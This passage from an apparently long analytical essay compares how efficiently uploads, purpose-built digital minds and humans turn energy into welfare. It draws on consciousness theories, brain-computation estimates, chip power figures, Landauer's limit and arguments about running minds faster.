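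The other theories have the same gap, since they mostly concern whether a system has experiences at all, while a hedonist needs experiences that feel good. Mogensen and colleagues point out that few theories of valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, could be applied to a digital system. *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, makes a start by suggesting that any mind that feels pain must be able to represent where its body is, gauge how strong the pain is, and let the pain affect its behaviour. It is not obvious how two neurons in a loop could do all of this. So the smallest mind with welfare is probably larger than the smallest conscious one, though it could still be far smaller than a human mind.

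### Integrated information theory

Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's physical causal structure. Its central quantity, Φ, measures how much causal power a system has over itself as a whole, beyond what its parts would have separately. Only a system with higher Φ than any system that overlaps with it counts as a subject, so one subject cannot contain another. Global workspace theory leaves that possibility open.

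Supporters of integrated information theory accept that some very simple systems are conscious. *Consciousness* (2014) attributes a small amount of experience to them, but none to heaps of sand, groups of people or networks in which signals only travel forward. The typical test cases in this literature are networks of three to six on-off units.

Under IIT, wiring matters more to a designer than activity, because silent neurons can contribute to experience as long as their connections work. Albantakis describes an experiment under way to test this prediction. If it is right, a formula that counts operations per joule leaves out part of what produces experience, since a silent unit performs almost no operations. A designer might then save energy by keeping much of a mind silent.

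However, IIT doesn't supply a value for *a*. Researchers can calculate Φ rigorously only for very small networks, because the numbers of states, subsystems and ways of dividing the system grow exponentially with size, so nobody can yet compare a million insect-sized networks with one human-sized network. Φ is also not a measure of pleasure, so a network with a very high Φ per joule could be conscious and miserable.

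### Ordinary chips

Everything so far assumes that the hardware can support experience. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested that assumption within IIT. They compared a simple network of on-off units with a basic stored-program computer, built from the same kind of units, that simulates the network perfectly. The two behave identically, but their causal structures differ, and IIT implies that their experiences differ too. This result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly every neuron in our brains, without having our experience.

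If they are right, an upload on an ordinary computer has no more welfare than a purpose-built mind on the same machine, and both have roughly none. The efficiency ratio between them is then meaningless, and living humans are more efficient than either, however many resources they use. *Consciousness* puts the amount of experience in such computers at "next to nothing", which is slightly more than zero. But any trace of experience would presumably come from the chip's circuits and not from the program, so a designer couldn't improve it by changing the program.

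Under IIT, consciousness does not require biology. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) holds that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious just as we are. Uploads could therefore have welfare on hardware whose physical connections resemble the brain's. They would lose some of the advantages of software, because they could not run on just any available server. A purpose-built mind would need special hardware too, but its designers could choose the most efficient wiring instead of copying the brain's.

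*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* recounts that David Chalmers asked why IIT should exclude ordinary computers, given that the theory considers every subsystem and every level of description and keeps those with the highest Φ. Its supporters can answer that running a system virtually doesn't give the machine that system's causal structure. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) objects that IIT would deny consciousness to a human-level AI on a conventional computer whatever its organisation or behaviour, and calls this a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism. Global workspace theory avoids this objection because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes, engineers can apparently build the features it requires into conventional systems.

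### Tiny subjects or unfinished theories

The small-network argument can be read as support for tiny minds. If the best theories of consciousness apply to networks with a handful of neurons, then those networks are conscious, and a designer could run enormous numbers of them on the energy one brain uses. Some researchers accept the first conclusion. Victor Lamme, who links consciousness to recurrent processing, allows that small networks have an almost vanishing amount of consciousness. Albantakis, who works on integrated information theory (IIT), argues that any complete theory must imply some simplest conscious system. She considers it unscientific to add a minimum size or a biological requirement merely to avoid an uncomfortable result.

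Herzog and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. They thought it more likely that the theories leave something out, and that recurrence, attention and complexity are necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. They also saw a problem with accepting tiny subjects. If two separate networks of three neurons are each conscious, connecting them might produce one subject, leave two, or create a new one for every loop. The theories they discuss also don't explain why a human brain has one unified experience instead of many small ones. IIT's rule about maxima addresses this problem, but it also leads to the theory's conclusion about digital computers.

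The second reading has more support. Scientists test theories of consciousness on healthy adults who can report what they experience, and whose brains are all large and share many other features. Such tests can show that losing recurrent processing removes consciousness from a human brain, but not that recurrent processing would be enough in a system without the other shared features. Albantakis is right that a size limit added only to save a theory explains nothing, but the theory may still have been incomplete without it.

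An argument about language models also makes it harder to attribute consciousness to tiny minds. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) starts from pairs of systems that give the same outputs, such as a recurrent network and a network without loops that reproduces its behaviour. If one of the pair is non-conscious, a worthwhile theory has to identify a difference between them that explains why the other is conscious. When the two differ in only a few properties, there are few candidates for that difference. This seems to be the case for a two-neuron network, because a table with a few rows can reproduce everything it does. Supporters of IIT would reply that the network's internal causal structure is the difference that matters. Albantakis objects that arguments of this kind leave out the first-person experience that gives people's reports their authority.

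In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) argues that we should remain agnostic about artificial consciousness because those who tie consciousness to biology and those who tie it to function both overestimate the scientific evidence for their views.

This doesn't show that human size is optimal. Whatever ingredient the theories lack could need few resources to build, in which case minds much smaller than ours would have welfare, or it could require most of a brain. The small-network argument doesn't settle which is true, so it can't support a figure for the design gain.

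### Running the same mind twice

If small minds are efficient, the plan that uses the fewest resources is to find one good design and run it a trillion times. That works only if each run adds another experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) uses the name Duplication for the view that each run does, and Unification for the rival view that two brains in exactly the same state share a single experience. He found only one defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff.

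Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is ethical. If Unification were true, there would be no hedonistic reason not to copy a brain in severe pain, because the copy would add no pain. Torture would also add no pain if the victim's exact brain state already existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state probably exists elsewhere, so under Unification nothing anyone did could cause pain or pleasure. This is a strong reason to reject Unification, but it mainly shows that the view would have unacceptable consequences and doesn't explain why two brains make two experiences.

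If the minds in a population are identical, the total of E × w for using all the available energy assumes Duplication, the view that each copy adds its own experience. Under Unification, identical copies share one experience, which would lower the total most for tiny minds because they have fewer ways to differ. A closed, deterministic system with 20 bits of memory has about a million possible states, and so at most about a million different histories. Running a trillion of these systems would mostly repeat experiences that already existed.

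To say when a mind has been duplicated, we need to know when one computation becomes two. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire lengthwise in a copper-wire computer that runs a conscious mind. Drawing an imaginary line along each wire changes nothing. Once the halves are insulated from each other, moving them apart doesn't seem to change anything important either. He concludes that the second mind appears when the insulation is added, because each half could then respond to different inputs without affecting the other.

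The independence of the parts therefore matters more than their number. If engineers double every logic gate but let the signals rejoin after each one, Bostrom thinks there is still only one experience. This is a problem for his later suggestion that hedonium could save resources by having many minds share most of their machinery. Identical minds that share nearly all their circuits may not count as many minds. Minds with different experiences might be able to share more, but each would need separate circuits for whatever makes it different.

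Bostrom argues that a computer with unreliable parts might support only a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85. Suppose each gate gives the correct output with 99% probability, and by luck a whole run contains no errors. As the gates become less reliable, the system passes gradually from running the program to producing random patterns that happen to match it. Bostrom sees no sensible place for experience to stop suddenly, so he proposes that its quantity falls smoothly while its quality stays the same. If he is right, saving energy by tolerating more errors could reduce the welfare a computer supports, even on runs where no errors occur.

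Fractional experience also weakens a well-known argument for uploading. Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that do the same job. If experience faded, the person would see red as a dull pink and yet sincerely report bright red, which Chalmers thought implausible. Bostrom replies that the quantity of experience could fade without changing what the experience is like, so the person would notice nothing. He doesn't claim this would happen, but if it did, an upload could report a normal inner life and still have less welfare than the formula predicts.

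### Counting neurons

Animals' brains differ so much in size that comparing them gives a rough way to estimate a. Some writers on animal welfare use neuron counts to weigh species against each other. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so by this measure a unit of human welfare counts for about 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare. If neuron count is also used as a proxy for resources, a equals 1, and larger minds would produce no more welfare per unit of resources than smaller ones.

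Rethink Priorities gives neuron counts some weight alongside other measures, but rejects them as the sole measure of moral weight. Neuron counts are a poor guide to computing power, which also depends on how many connections neurons have, how far apart they are and how fast they can fire. More brain tissue doesn't reliably mean stronger feeling either. One study found that people with a thicker cortex in a particular region were more sensitive to pain, but others linked more pain to less volume in pain-related areas. Bees have few neurons but can recognise objects across different senses and play. Intelligence may also reduce suffering, because someone in pain can tell themselves that it will soon be over.

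Other people think the number of neurons matters more. In a discussion of *Yes shrimp matter*, one commenter argues that consciousness grows more than proportionally with neurons, which would put *a* above 1 and make large minds best. A reply cites one of Rethink Priorities' models, which gives shrimp a welfare range of 0.43. A welfare range measures how well and how badly an animal's life can go compared with a human's. The model averages physiological measurements of pain processing and sometimes borrows data from other species, so the figure is weak evidence. But *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly* fairly asks critics for a reason to think that neuron counts track how intense pain can be.

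A large brain might still matter more if it contained many subjects at once. Rethink Priorities' *Do brains contain many conscious subsystems* considers this unlikely on standard versions of functionalism, because a group of neurons inside a brain rarely has the right relationships to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour. A companion post on counting subjects gives at most a 10% chance that split-brain patients, whose hemispheres surgeons have disconnected, contain more than one subject. Shulman and Bostrom also raise the possibility that a larger mind could be "more conscious" and so have more pleasure at the same intensity. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists a version of this as an open question.

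People who reject neuron counts as a measure of welfare are concerned with animals, but if small animals feel almost as intensely as humans do, there is also reason to expect large gains from small digital minds. Suppose a chicken can feel pleasure and pain a third as intensely as a human. Since a human has 390 times as many neurons, the exponent a is about 0.18, and a chicken-sized mind has 130 times as much welfare per neuron as a human-sized one. This assumes that a digital mind could copy whatever makes small brains efficient, and that energy use rises in proportion to the number of neurons.

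## Estimates of the energy and computation a mind needs

A neuron count is only a rough guide to a mind's energy use, and a digital mind has no neurons. Comparing humans with digital minds in joules requires estimates of the power a human life uses and the number of operations per second a computer must perform to run a comparable mind.

### What a human life uses

Most estimates of the human brain's power use fall between 10 and 20 watts, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts, including the brain's share. The United States uses nearly 10,000 watts per person, including heating, transport and industry, and much of Western Europe uses less than half of that.

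A watt is one joule per second, so a second of human life uses about 20 joules if one counts only the brain, 100 if one counts the whole body, and 10,000 if one counts all the energy a rich society uses per person. The brain's figure is the right one for asking how efficiently neural tissue turns energy into experience. Because a brain needs a body, 100 joules is closer to the minimum for keeping a human alive. Much of the 10,000 joules is wasted on things like heating empty rooms, and some of it improves people's lives beyond what survival requires.

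### How many operations match a brain

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts while writing his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured computing power in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

Carlsmith's main method was to estimate how much computation it would take to model the brain's parts well enough to reproduce what the brain can do. Neurons send electrical pulses called spikes, and roughly 10^14 spikes cross the junctions between neurons, called synapses, every second. The model must calculate the effect of each one, and also when each neuron fires. A very simple rule for firing, applied at coarse time steps, takes about 10^13 FLOPs per second for the whole brain. A richer model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes about 10^15. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which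 track the currents of ions through a neuron's membrane, take about 10^17, which Carlsmith thinks is more than necessary. On some views learning adds little, because the method that trains most artificial networks only about doubles the computation needed to run one.

Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching the human brain's performance on tasks plausibly takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

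As a check, Carlsmith scaled up from a task that machines already do. An efficient image classifier needs about 10^9 FLOPs per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second. If such a task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, and human-level vision would take a hundred times as much computation as the classifier, the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOPs per second. Carlsmith admits that he made up several of the inputs, so the agreement with his main estimate is weak support for it.

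All these figures are for performing tasks such as writing code, reviewing a paper or recognising a face. The estimate of 10^15 can serve as a guess at the requirements of a mind with welfare only if the organisation that lets a system do these tasks also produces experience.

### How much an emulation needs

An upload must do more than perform like its original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might write like its author, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the author would have the memory if and only if the author did.

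Nobody knows how detailed an emulation of a human brain must be. The *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives estimates from 10^15 to 10^30 floating-point operations per second, depending on the level of detail. The lowest estimate is for a model that treats groups of neurons as units. Modelling a network of individual spiking neurons takes about 10^18, modelling the electrical behaviour along each neuron's branches about 10^22, and modelling the cell's chemistry 10^25 or more.

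Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the hardware requirements as radically uncertain. They calculated the requirements for two fairly simple models. In the first, each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. In the second, each neuron has five sections with their own ion currents, and its synapses grow stronger or weaker for a few seconds after use. They judge that simulating a human brain would take a very large cluster of chips, but no larger than Colossus, which xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors. One team has already run a simplified human-scale model on 14,000 graphics processors.

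Even the second case leaves out long-term changes to synapses, so the emulated person could not form new memories. It also omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. Including them may only slightly improve predictions of when neurons fire, but they could be among the most important things in the brain for welfare, since drugs that act on them change people's moods. An emulation that left them out to save computation might lack what made the original person happy or miserable.

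Better programming could reduce the computation an emulation needs. Most emulations update every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds, even when nothing has happened there. An event-driven emulation updates a neuron or synapse only when a spike reaches it, which can cut the computation by a factor of a hundred or more. The reduction is smaller in dense networks with high firing rates, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are hard to treat this way because their variables change continuously.

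### The cost of copying parts instead of functions

A chip can multiply two large numbers in one operation, while a person who does it in their head uses an enormous number of neural spikes. A chip that emulates the person has to compute all those spikes to get the same product, even though its own circuits could multiply the numbers directly.

Emulating a computer at too low a level also takes far more computation than necessary. The 6502 microprocessor ran at about 1 million cycles per second. When enthusiasts simulated its individual transistors on a machine with roughly a thousand times that clock speed, the simulated chip managed about 1,000 cycles per second. Accounting for the faster machine, Carlsmith puts the slowdown at around a million. He makes a similar calculation for the V100, an older Nvidia processor with 20 billion transistors and a clock speed of a billion cycles per second.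 Someone who didn't understand the chip might budget one operation per transistor per cycle, or 2 × 10^19 operations per second, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 that the V100 delivers.

Brains give some reason to expect an overhead of this kind. Neurons are noisy, and many of them may represent the same quantity so that their errors average out. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. A chip can store ten numbers reliably without thousands of noisy copies. The brain also evolved through changes to existing designs, and was limited by slow cells, the size of the skull and a short genome. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports Ray Kurzweil's 2005 estimates that emulating the brain's parts would take 10^19 calculations per second, but doing what its regions do would take only 10^16,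 which allows for a thousandfold overhead.

This overhead is the first part of the design gain that anyone can quantify. In the formula for welfare efficiency, it lowers the share of operations that serve experience, because most of an upload's operations would go into reproducing membranes and noise. If an upload takes 10^18 operations per second and a purpose-built mind with equal welfare takes 10^15, the overhead alone makes r 0.001. If the upload has to reproduce the electrical behaviour of every branch, at 10^22 operations per second, r falls to one ten-millionth. If a model at 10^15 is faithful enough to count as an upload, this comparison yields no gain, though a designer might still find a way to produce the same welfare with fewer operations.

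Engineers might reduce the computational advantage of purpose-built minds over uploads by replacing each group of an upload's neurons with a short program that does the same job. The person would keep their memories, attachments and habits, so this edit threatens identity less than edits that make a mind easier to please. But it requires knowing what each circuit computes, which neuroscientists mostly don't. Jonas and Kording, whose work Carlsmith describes, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor. They could observe and alter everything in it, but still failed to recover how the chip organises its processing. A designer who starts from scratch avoids this problem because they don't have to decipher a brain.

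Some of the apparent overhead may also be part of the experience. If what a mind feels depends on the causal detail inside its neurons, a short program that reproduces its behaviour would not reproduce its welfare. The program would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, and the energy it saved would not yield any more welfare. Computational functionalism alone doesn't rule this out, because it leaves open which computation matters and how finely to describe it.

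### The sum on a present-day chip

Colossus has a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 10^15 for each of its H100s. Carlsmith thinks this second figure is probably enough to match a human brain. Nvidia rates the H100 at a maximum of 700 watts, so a mind running at human speed on one H100 at full power would use 700 joules for each second of its life. Nvidia's later B200 would reduce this to roughly 450 joules.

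The table applies the H100's figure to other estimates. The last three columns divide the energy by what a human brain, a human body and an average American use in the same second.

| Mind | Operations per second | Joules per subjective second | Compared with a brain | Compared with a body | Compared with an American's total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low end | 10^13 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
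| Probably enough, on his view | 10^15 | 700 | 35 | 7 | 0.07 |
| His high end | 10^17 | 70,000 | 3,500 | 700 | 7 |
| Emulation of spiking neurons | 10^18 | 700,000 | 35,000 | 7,000 | 70 |
| Emulation of electrical detail | 10^22 | 7 billion | 350 million | 70 million | 700,000 |

At 10^15 operations per second, the digital mind uses 35 times as much energy as a brain and 7 times as much as a body, but only a fourteenth of what an American uses across the economy. Whether it uses more energy than a human therefore depends on whether the comparison counts only the brain or all the energy a person uses.

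Uploads look less efficient than is usually assumed. An emulation of spiking neurons on an H100 would be 35,000 times less efficient than the brain it copied, whereas the invented figures earlier in this reference made an upload 100 times as efficient as its original. The emulation would be less efficient even if the human's energy use included a per-person share of all the energy used by the American economy. Changing substrate would therefore reduce efficiency at present, unless a very coarse emulation turns out to be enough.

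The comparison with the economy includes roads, hospitals and factories in the human's total, but only the chip in the digital mind's. Data centres also need cooling, and somebody has to mine the silicon, build the processors and replace them every few years. A fair comparison would include all of this, which would make the last column less favourable to machines. The size of the change depends on how many minds can share the same infrastructure.

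The sum covers only arithmetic, but a mind also needs memory. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has as much memory as it needs and can move data freely. The lowest storage estimate in the 2008 roadmap was 5 × 10^15 bits, about 625 terabytes, while one H100 has 80 gigabytes. Storing the state of the mind would therefore take nearly 8,000 H100s, even though the sum implies that one could run it. When Izhikevich simulated a brain of human size, storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

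Future chips may not fix this. According to figures that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, peak computing speed has been growing about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they can exchange data has grown 1.4-fold. Neuromorphic hardware suits emulation better because, like the brain, it places memory beside the circuits that use it. Intel's Hala Point system has over 1.15 billion artificial neurons, but a human brain has about 75 times as many neurons.

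### What it costs to keep a mind alive

Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative ratio of 120 digital minds to one human implies less than 1 watt per digital mind if only the energy used by the human's body counts, and about 83 watts if an average American's total energy use does. A mind that needed 10^15 operations per second would exceed the 83-watt limit by a factor of about 8 on an H100 and about 5 on a B200. Mathers was right that the ratio needed support, but it is not far-fetched. A few more generations of chips could bring such a mind under 83 watts, and a mind that needed only 10^14 operations per second would already be under it.

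Digital minds may already be cheaper to power than humans are to feed. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 700 watts costs $1.68 a day, less than most people in rich countries spend on food. But the chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and wears out or becomes obsolete within years, so for now the hardware costs much more than the electricity. These costs differ between uploads and purpose-built minds only to the extent that the two require different numbers of operations or amounts of memory.

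### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum price for one step in ordinary computing, the erasure of information. Consider a circuit that takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When the output is 0, nobody can work out from it which of three possible inputs went in. The circuit has merged several states into one, and since the total disorder of the world cannot fall, the lost distinction has to go into the surroundings as heat. Rolf Landauer calculated the least energy this takes for one bit:

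E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At body temperature E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain that uses 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Carlsmith wanted to use this as a ceiling on the computation needed to match a brain, but he explains that a limit on bits erased is hard to convert into a limit on operations, because the brain might do useful work in steps that erase very little. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in the old one, without knowing whether the old bridge was brick or steel. He still thinks the ceiling probably holds, mainly because the experts he spoke to expected the brain to waste far more energy than Landauer's minimum at every step.

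Chips could become far more efficient before reaching the limit. One of the more efficient digital methods of multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases about 512 bits, which takes at least 1.5 × 10^-18 joules. An H100 uses 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, nearly half a million times as much. At the limit, a mind that needs 10^15 such operations per second would run on 0.0015 watts, about 1/13,000 of the brain's power.

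Conventional chips are unlikely to come close to Landauer's limit. Carlsmith cites a projection that their energy use would level off at between 1,000 and 100,000 times that limit. The same mind would then use between 1.5 and 150 watts. At 1.5 watts it would be 13 times as efficient as a bare brain. At 150 watts it would be 7 times less efficient than the brain, though it would still use nearly 70 times less power than an American. Emulating spiking neurons, which takes a thousand times as many operations, would require at least 1,500 watts. On this projection, uploads that needed that much detail would never be as efficient as the brains they came from, and they would be more efficient than human lives only if the count included the energy used by the economy.

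### Computing without erasing

A computer that never erases anything is not bound by Landauer's limit. Any computation can in principle run in logically reversible steps, where the input can always be recovered from the output. For example, multiplication becomes reversible if the machine keeps one of the two numbers it multiplied. The leftover information would soon fill the memory, so the machine copies its answer and then runs the computation backwards to clear its workspace. The extra time and memory this takes appear manageable.

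Reversible steps save energy only if the physical parts also move with almost no friction or other loss, and these parts generally lose less energy when they move more slowly. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, told Carlsmith that this trade-off between speed and loss is the biggest challenge. He has said elsewhere that meeting it would take engineering far more advanced than that of today's best devices.

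If someone built such machines, there would be no known minimum to the energy used per step, and welfare per joule could keep rising as long as engineers could make the parts less wasteful. Minds might have to run slowly, but that matters little to a total utilitarian who counts welfare by subjective time. Uploads and purpose-built minds could both use the machines. If the energy per operation fell by the same factor for both, the ratio of their welfare per joule would stay the same, and uploads would keep their overhead. But memory and time would replace energy as the scarce resources, so comparing the two in joules would be less useful for estimating how many minds of each kind could exist.

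Cooling the computer is a less exotic way to lower the limit, since E is proportional to temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the limit is about a hundredth of its value at body temperature. On Earth, a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saves. In deep space, the computer could stay cold without a refrigerator, but cold objects radiate heat very slowly.

### Whether the brain is already near the limit

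Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, has argued that the brain is close to the best that physics allows for a conventional computer of its kind. If he is right, the gain from running a mind on chips instead of a bare brain is small, however good chips become.

If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts, each operation uses 2 × 10^-14 joules, about 7 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Cannell argues that this minimum is the wrong standard. An operation as complex as a multiplication takes hundreds of erasures. If each of the brain's operations takes 512, as an 8-bit multiplication does, the gap narrows to about 13,000. Landauer's minimum also applies to slow, unreliable erasure, and Cannell thinks that a fast, reliable switch needs something like an electronvolt, roughly 50 times as much. That leaves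 a factor of about 250. He attributes most of the brain's remaining energy use to moving signals along its wiring, and argues that ordinary wires lose energy along their whole length, in brains and computer chips alike.

Critics on the same forum attacked the last two steps. A reliable switch needs a high energy barrier to keep its state from flipping by accident, but a well-designed device could recover most of the energy used to raise that barrier. The loss along a wire is also avoidable in principle, since light travels for kilometres through optical fibre with little loss and superconductors carry current with almost no resistance. These replies show that Cannell's limit applies only to a certain class of machine, which includes nearly every chip made today.

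Most of the evidence in Carlsmith also goes against the idea that the brain is near a fundamental limit. One study he cites found that synapses and cells use between 100,000 and 100 million times the thermodynamic minimum for each bit they register. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates at least 10 billion kT, where kT is the basic unit of heat energy at a given temperature, and the physicist David Wolpert pointed out that the spike passes on only a single bit. In Cannell's defence, a spike passes its bit to thousands of synapses through a long, branching fibre, so the energy per delivery is thousands of times smaller. Evolution can also produce extremely efficient systems, such as the machinery cells use to build proteins, which operates within about a factor of ten of Landauer's limit.

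Cannell seems to be right that the brain's energy efficiency is hard to beat with warm, ordinary electronics, which agrees with the projection of 1.5 to 150 watts, though his critics also seem to be right that hardware that used better physics would beat it. His argument covers only the brain's 20 watts, not the other 9,980 watts that an American uses. He also takes as given the job the brain does, including its legacy structure.

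### Minds per star

The largest figure in this debate comes from Bostrom's 2003 estimates of what a civilisation loses by settling space late. He assumed that about 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star. To calculate the number of simulated people, he divided the estimated capacity of a star-powered computer, 10^42 operations per second, by 10^17, a typical figure for the human brain. The result is 10^25 minds per star, a million billion times the number of biological humans.

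In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) use the same figure of 10^25 minds to warn that if even a small fraction of them lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

The factor of 10^15 comes entirely from the change in substrate, not from the design of the minds. Bostrom divided the available computing power by the processing power of a human brain, so he was counting human minds run in software. Uploads would therefore get the whole gain, and the figure is no reason to prefer purpose-built minds to them.

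Lower energy use per mind explains little of the factor of 10^15 between the simulated and biological populations. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which gives each of 10^25 minds 38 watts, nearly twice what a human brain uses. Bostrom's simulated people are therefore no more energy-efficient than bare brains. They are so numerous because their computer captures all of the Sun's light, while the Earth intercepts about one part in two billion. If space habitats also caught all the sunlight and used it without loss, they could support about 4 × 10^22 biological humans at 10,000 watts per person. The simulated population would then be about 260 times larger, instead of 10^15 times.

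It may be much harder to fill a solar system with habitats than with computers, so part of the difference is a real advantage of software. But Bostrom chose 10^10 as a conservative assumption, not as an upper limit for biology. He wanted to show that the loss from delay would be huge even without digital minds.

A star could support more minds if each were designed to need fewer operations per second. With the same 10^42 operations per second, purpose-built minds that need 10^15 each would number 10^27 per star, a hundred times Bostrom's figure, and those that need 10^13 each would number 10^29. Uploads that need 10^22 each would number only 10^20.

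## Running minds faster, and whether felt time counts

Bostrom's count of minds per star assumes that each mind runs at human speed. The same computer could instead run a thousandth as many minds a thousand times faster, using the same number of operations and the same energy. Whether this changes total welfare depends on whether welfare builds up with felt time or clock time.

### How fast a digital mind could run

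Chips run at billions of cycles a second, millions of times faster than neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than human minds, and perhaps millions.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of uploads, which he calls "ems". The chapter *Scales* compares the speed of nerves and electronics. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between 1 million and 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch 10 billion times faster. Emulating a neuron takes many switching cycles, but if a program needs 10,000 of them to work out whether a neuron fires, the emulation could still run about a million times faster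 than the brain.

### Why speed doesn't save energy

A mind that runs twice as fast performs twice as many operations per second, so it uses about twice the power. Each subjective second takes half as long, so it uses about the same energy as before. If a mind needs n operations per subjective second and each uses e joules, a subjective second uses n × e joules at any speed.

Hanson similarly thinks that the whole cost of an upload, including hardware and cooling, is proportional to its speed over a range that probably extends at least a million times above and below human speed. This is possible because the brain consists of many slow cells working at once, so engineers can run an upload faster by dividing the cells among more processors. In his blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, he adds that above this range each 1% increase in speed raises the cost by more than 1%, up to a maximum of perhaps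 a billion times human speed.

Adding processors doesn't by itself produce more welfare per kilogram. A thousand chips that can run one mind at a thousand times human speed could instead run a thousand minds at human speed and produce the same total subjective time. The single fast mind needs less memory, however, because only one mind has to be stored. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that doubling a mind's speed takes about twice the computing power but about the same amount of memory.

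That could matter a great deal for uploads. On the storage estimate given earlier, holding a mind's state would take nearly 8,000 H100s. If one of them could do the arithmetic at human speed, almost all of that computing power would sit idle. Running the mind at 8,000 times human speed would keep all the chips busy and yield nearly 8,000 times as much subjective time per kilogram of hardware, provided the chips could read their memory fast enough. Memory may also draw power just to keep its contents, and a faster mind does save energy to the extent that it spreads that power over more subjective seconds.

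Speed also produces more subjective life per calendar year, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that the gains can go to individuals who already exist. This matters most to people who reject the total view. Someone who cares only about making existing people happy has no reason to create a thousand new minds, but may have a reason to give an existing upload a thousand times as much life.

### A mind at a thousand times human speed

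A mind that needs 10^15 operations per subjective second, the figure Carlsmith thought probably enough to match a brain, would need 10^18 operations per second to run at 1,000 times human speed. That would take about a thousand H100s, which together draw 700 kilowatts. A subjective day would pass in 86 seconds and an eighty-year life in 29 days. The electricity would cost about $1,680 per calendar day, or $1.68 per subjective day, the same as at human speed.

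The parts of this mind could be far apart. A nerve signal travelling at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain. A mind running a thousand times faster has only 10 microseconds for the same step, but a signal at half the speed of light covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. Even with delays from switches and memory, the mind could probably be spread across a large data centre.

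Social contact is harder for fast minds to arrange. Hanson calculates that minds at this speed can meet naturally in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. A human friend who took a minute to answer a question would keep a fast mind waiting for what felt like nearly 17 hours. On an objective-list theory that counts friendship, speed therefore helps most when a mind's friends run fast too.

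At a million times human speed, signals would have only 10 nanoseconds to travel, so the whole machine would have to fit within about 1.5 metres. On H100s it would draw 700 megawatts in that space, the output of a large power station. Even the best projected chips, which would use 1.5 watts to run the mind at human speed, would draw 1.5 megawatts. Spreading the chips out makes them easier to cool but lengthens the signal paths. Hanson expects fast uploads to crowd into dense cities where cooling pipes fill roughly half the volume.

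### When slower is cheaper

In reversible computers, the energy lost per operation rises with speed. Earley, of the chip company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving such a chip's clock speed cuts its energy use to a quarter. Two chips at half speed can then do the work of one at full speed for half the energy.

A simple model gives the best clock speed. If a chip costs h to rent per second and performs f operations in that time, the rent per operation is h/f. If the energy cost per operation rises in proportion to speed, it is k × f for some constant k. The total,

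cost per operation = h/f + k × f

is lowest when the two terms are equal. This matches Hanson's claim that uploads on reversible hardware would spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling.

A total utilitarian with plenty of chips and little energy would choose a slower clock. At first the minds needn't slow down, because engineers can spread each mind over more chips. Once a mind can't be divided any further, saving more energy means running it more slowly. From that point, running a mind faster lowers welfare per joule, even if felt time is what counts.

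### Whether designed minds could go faster

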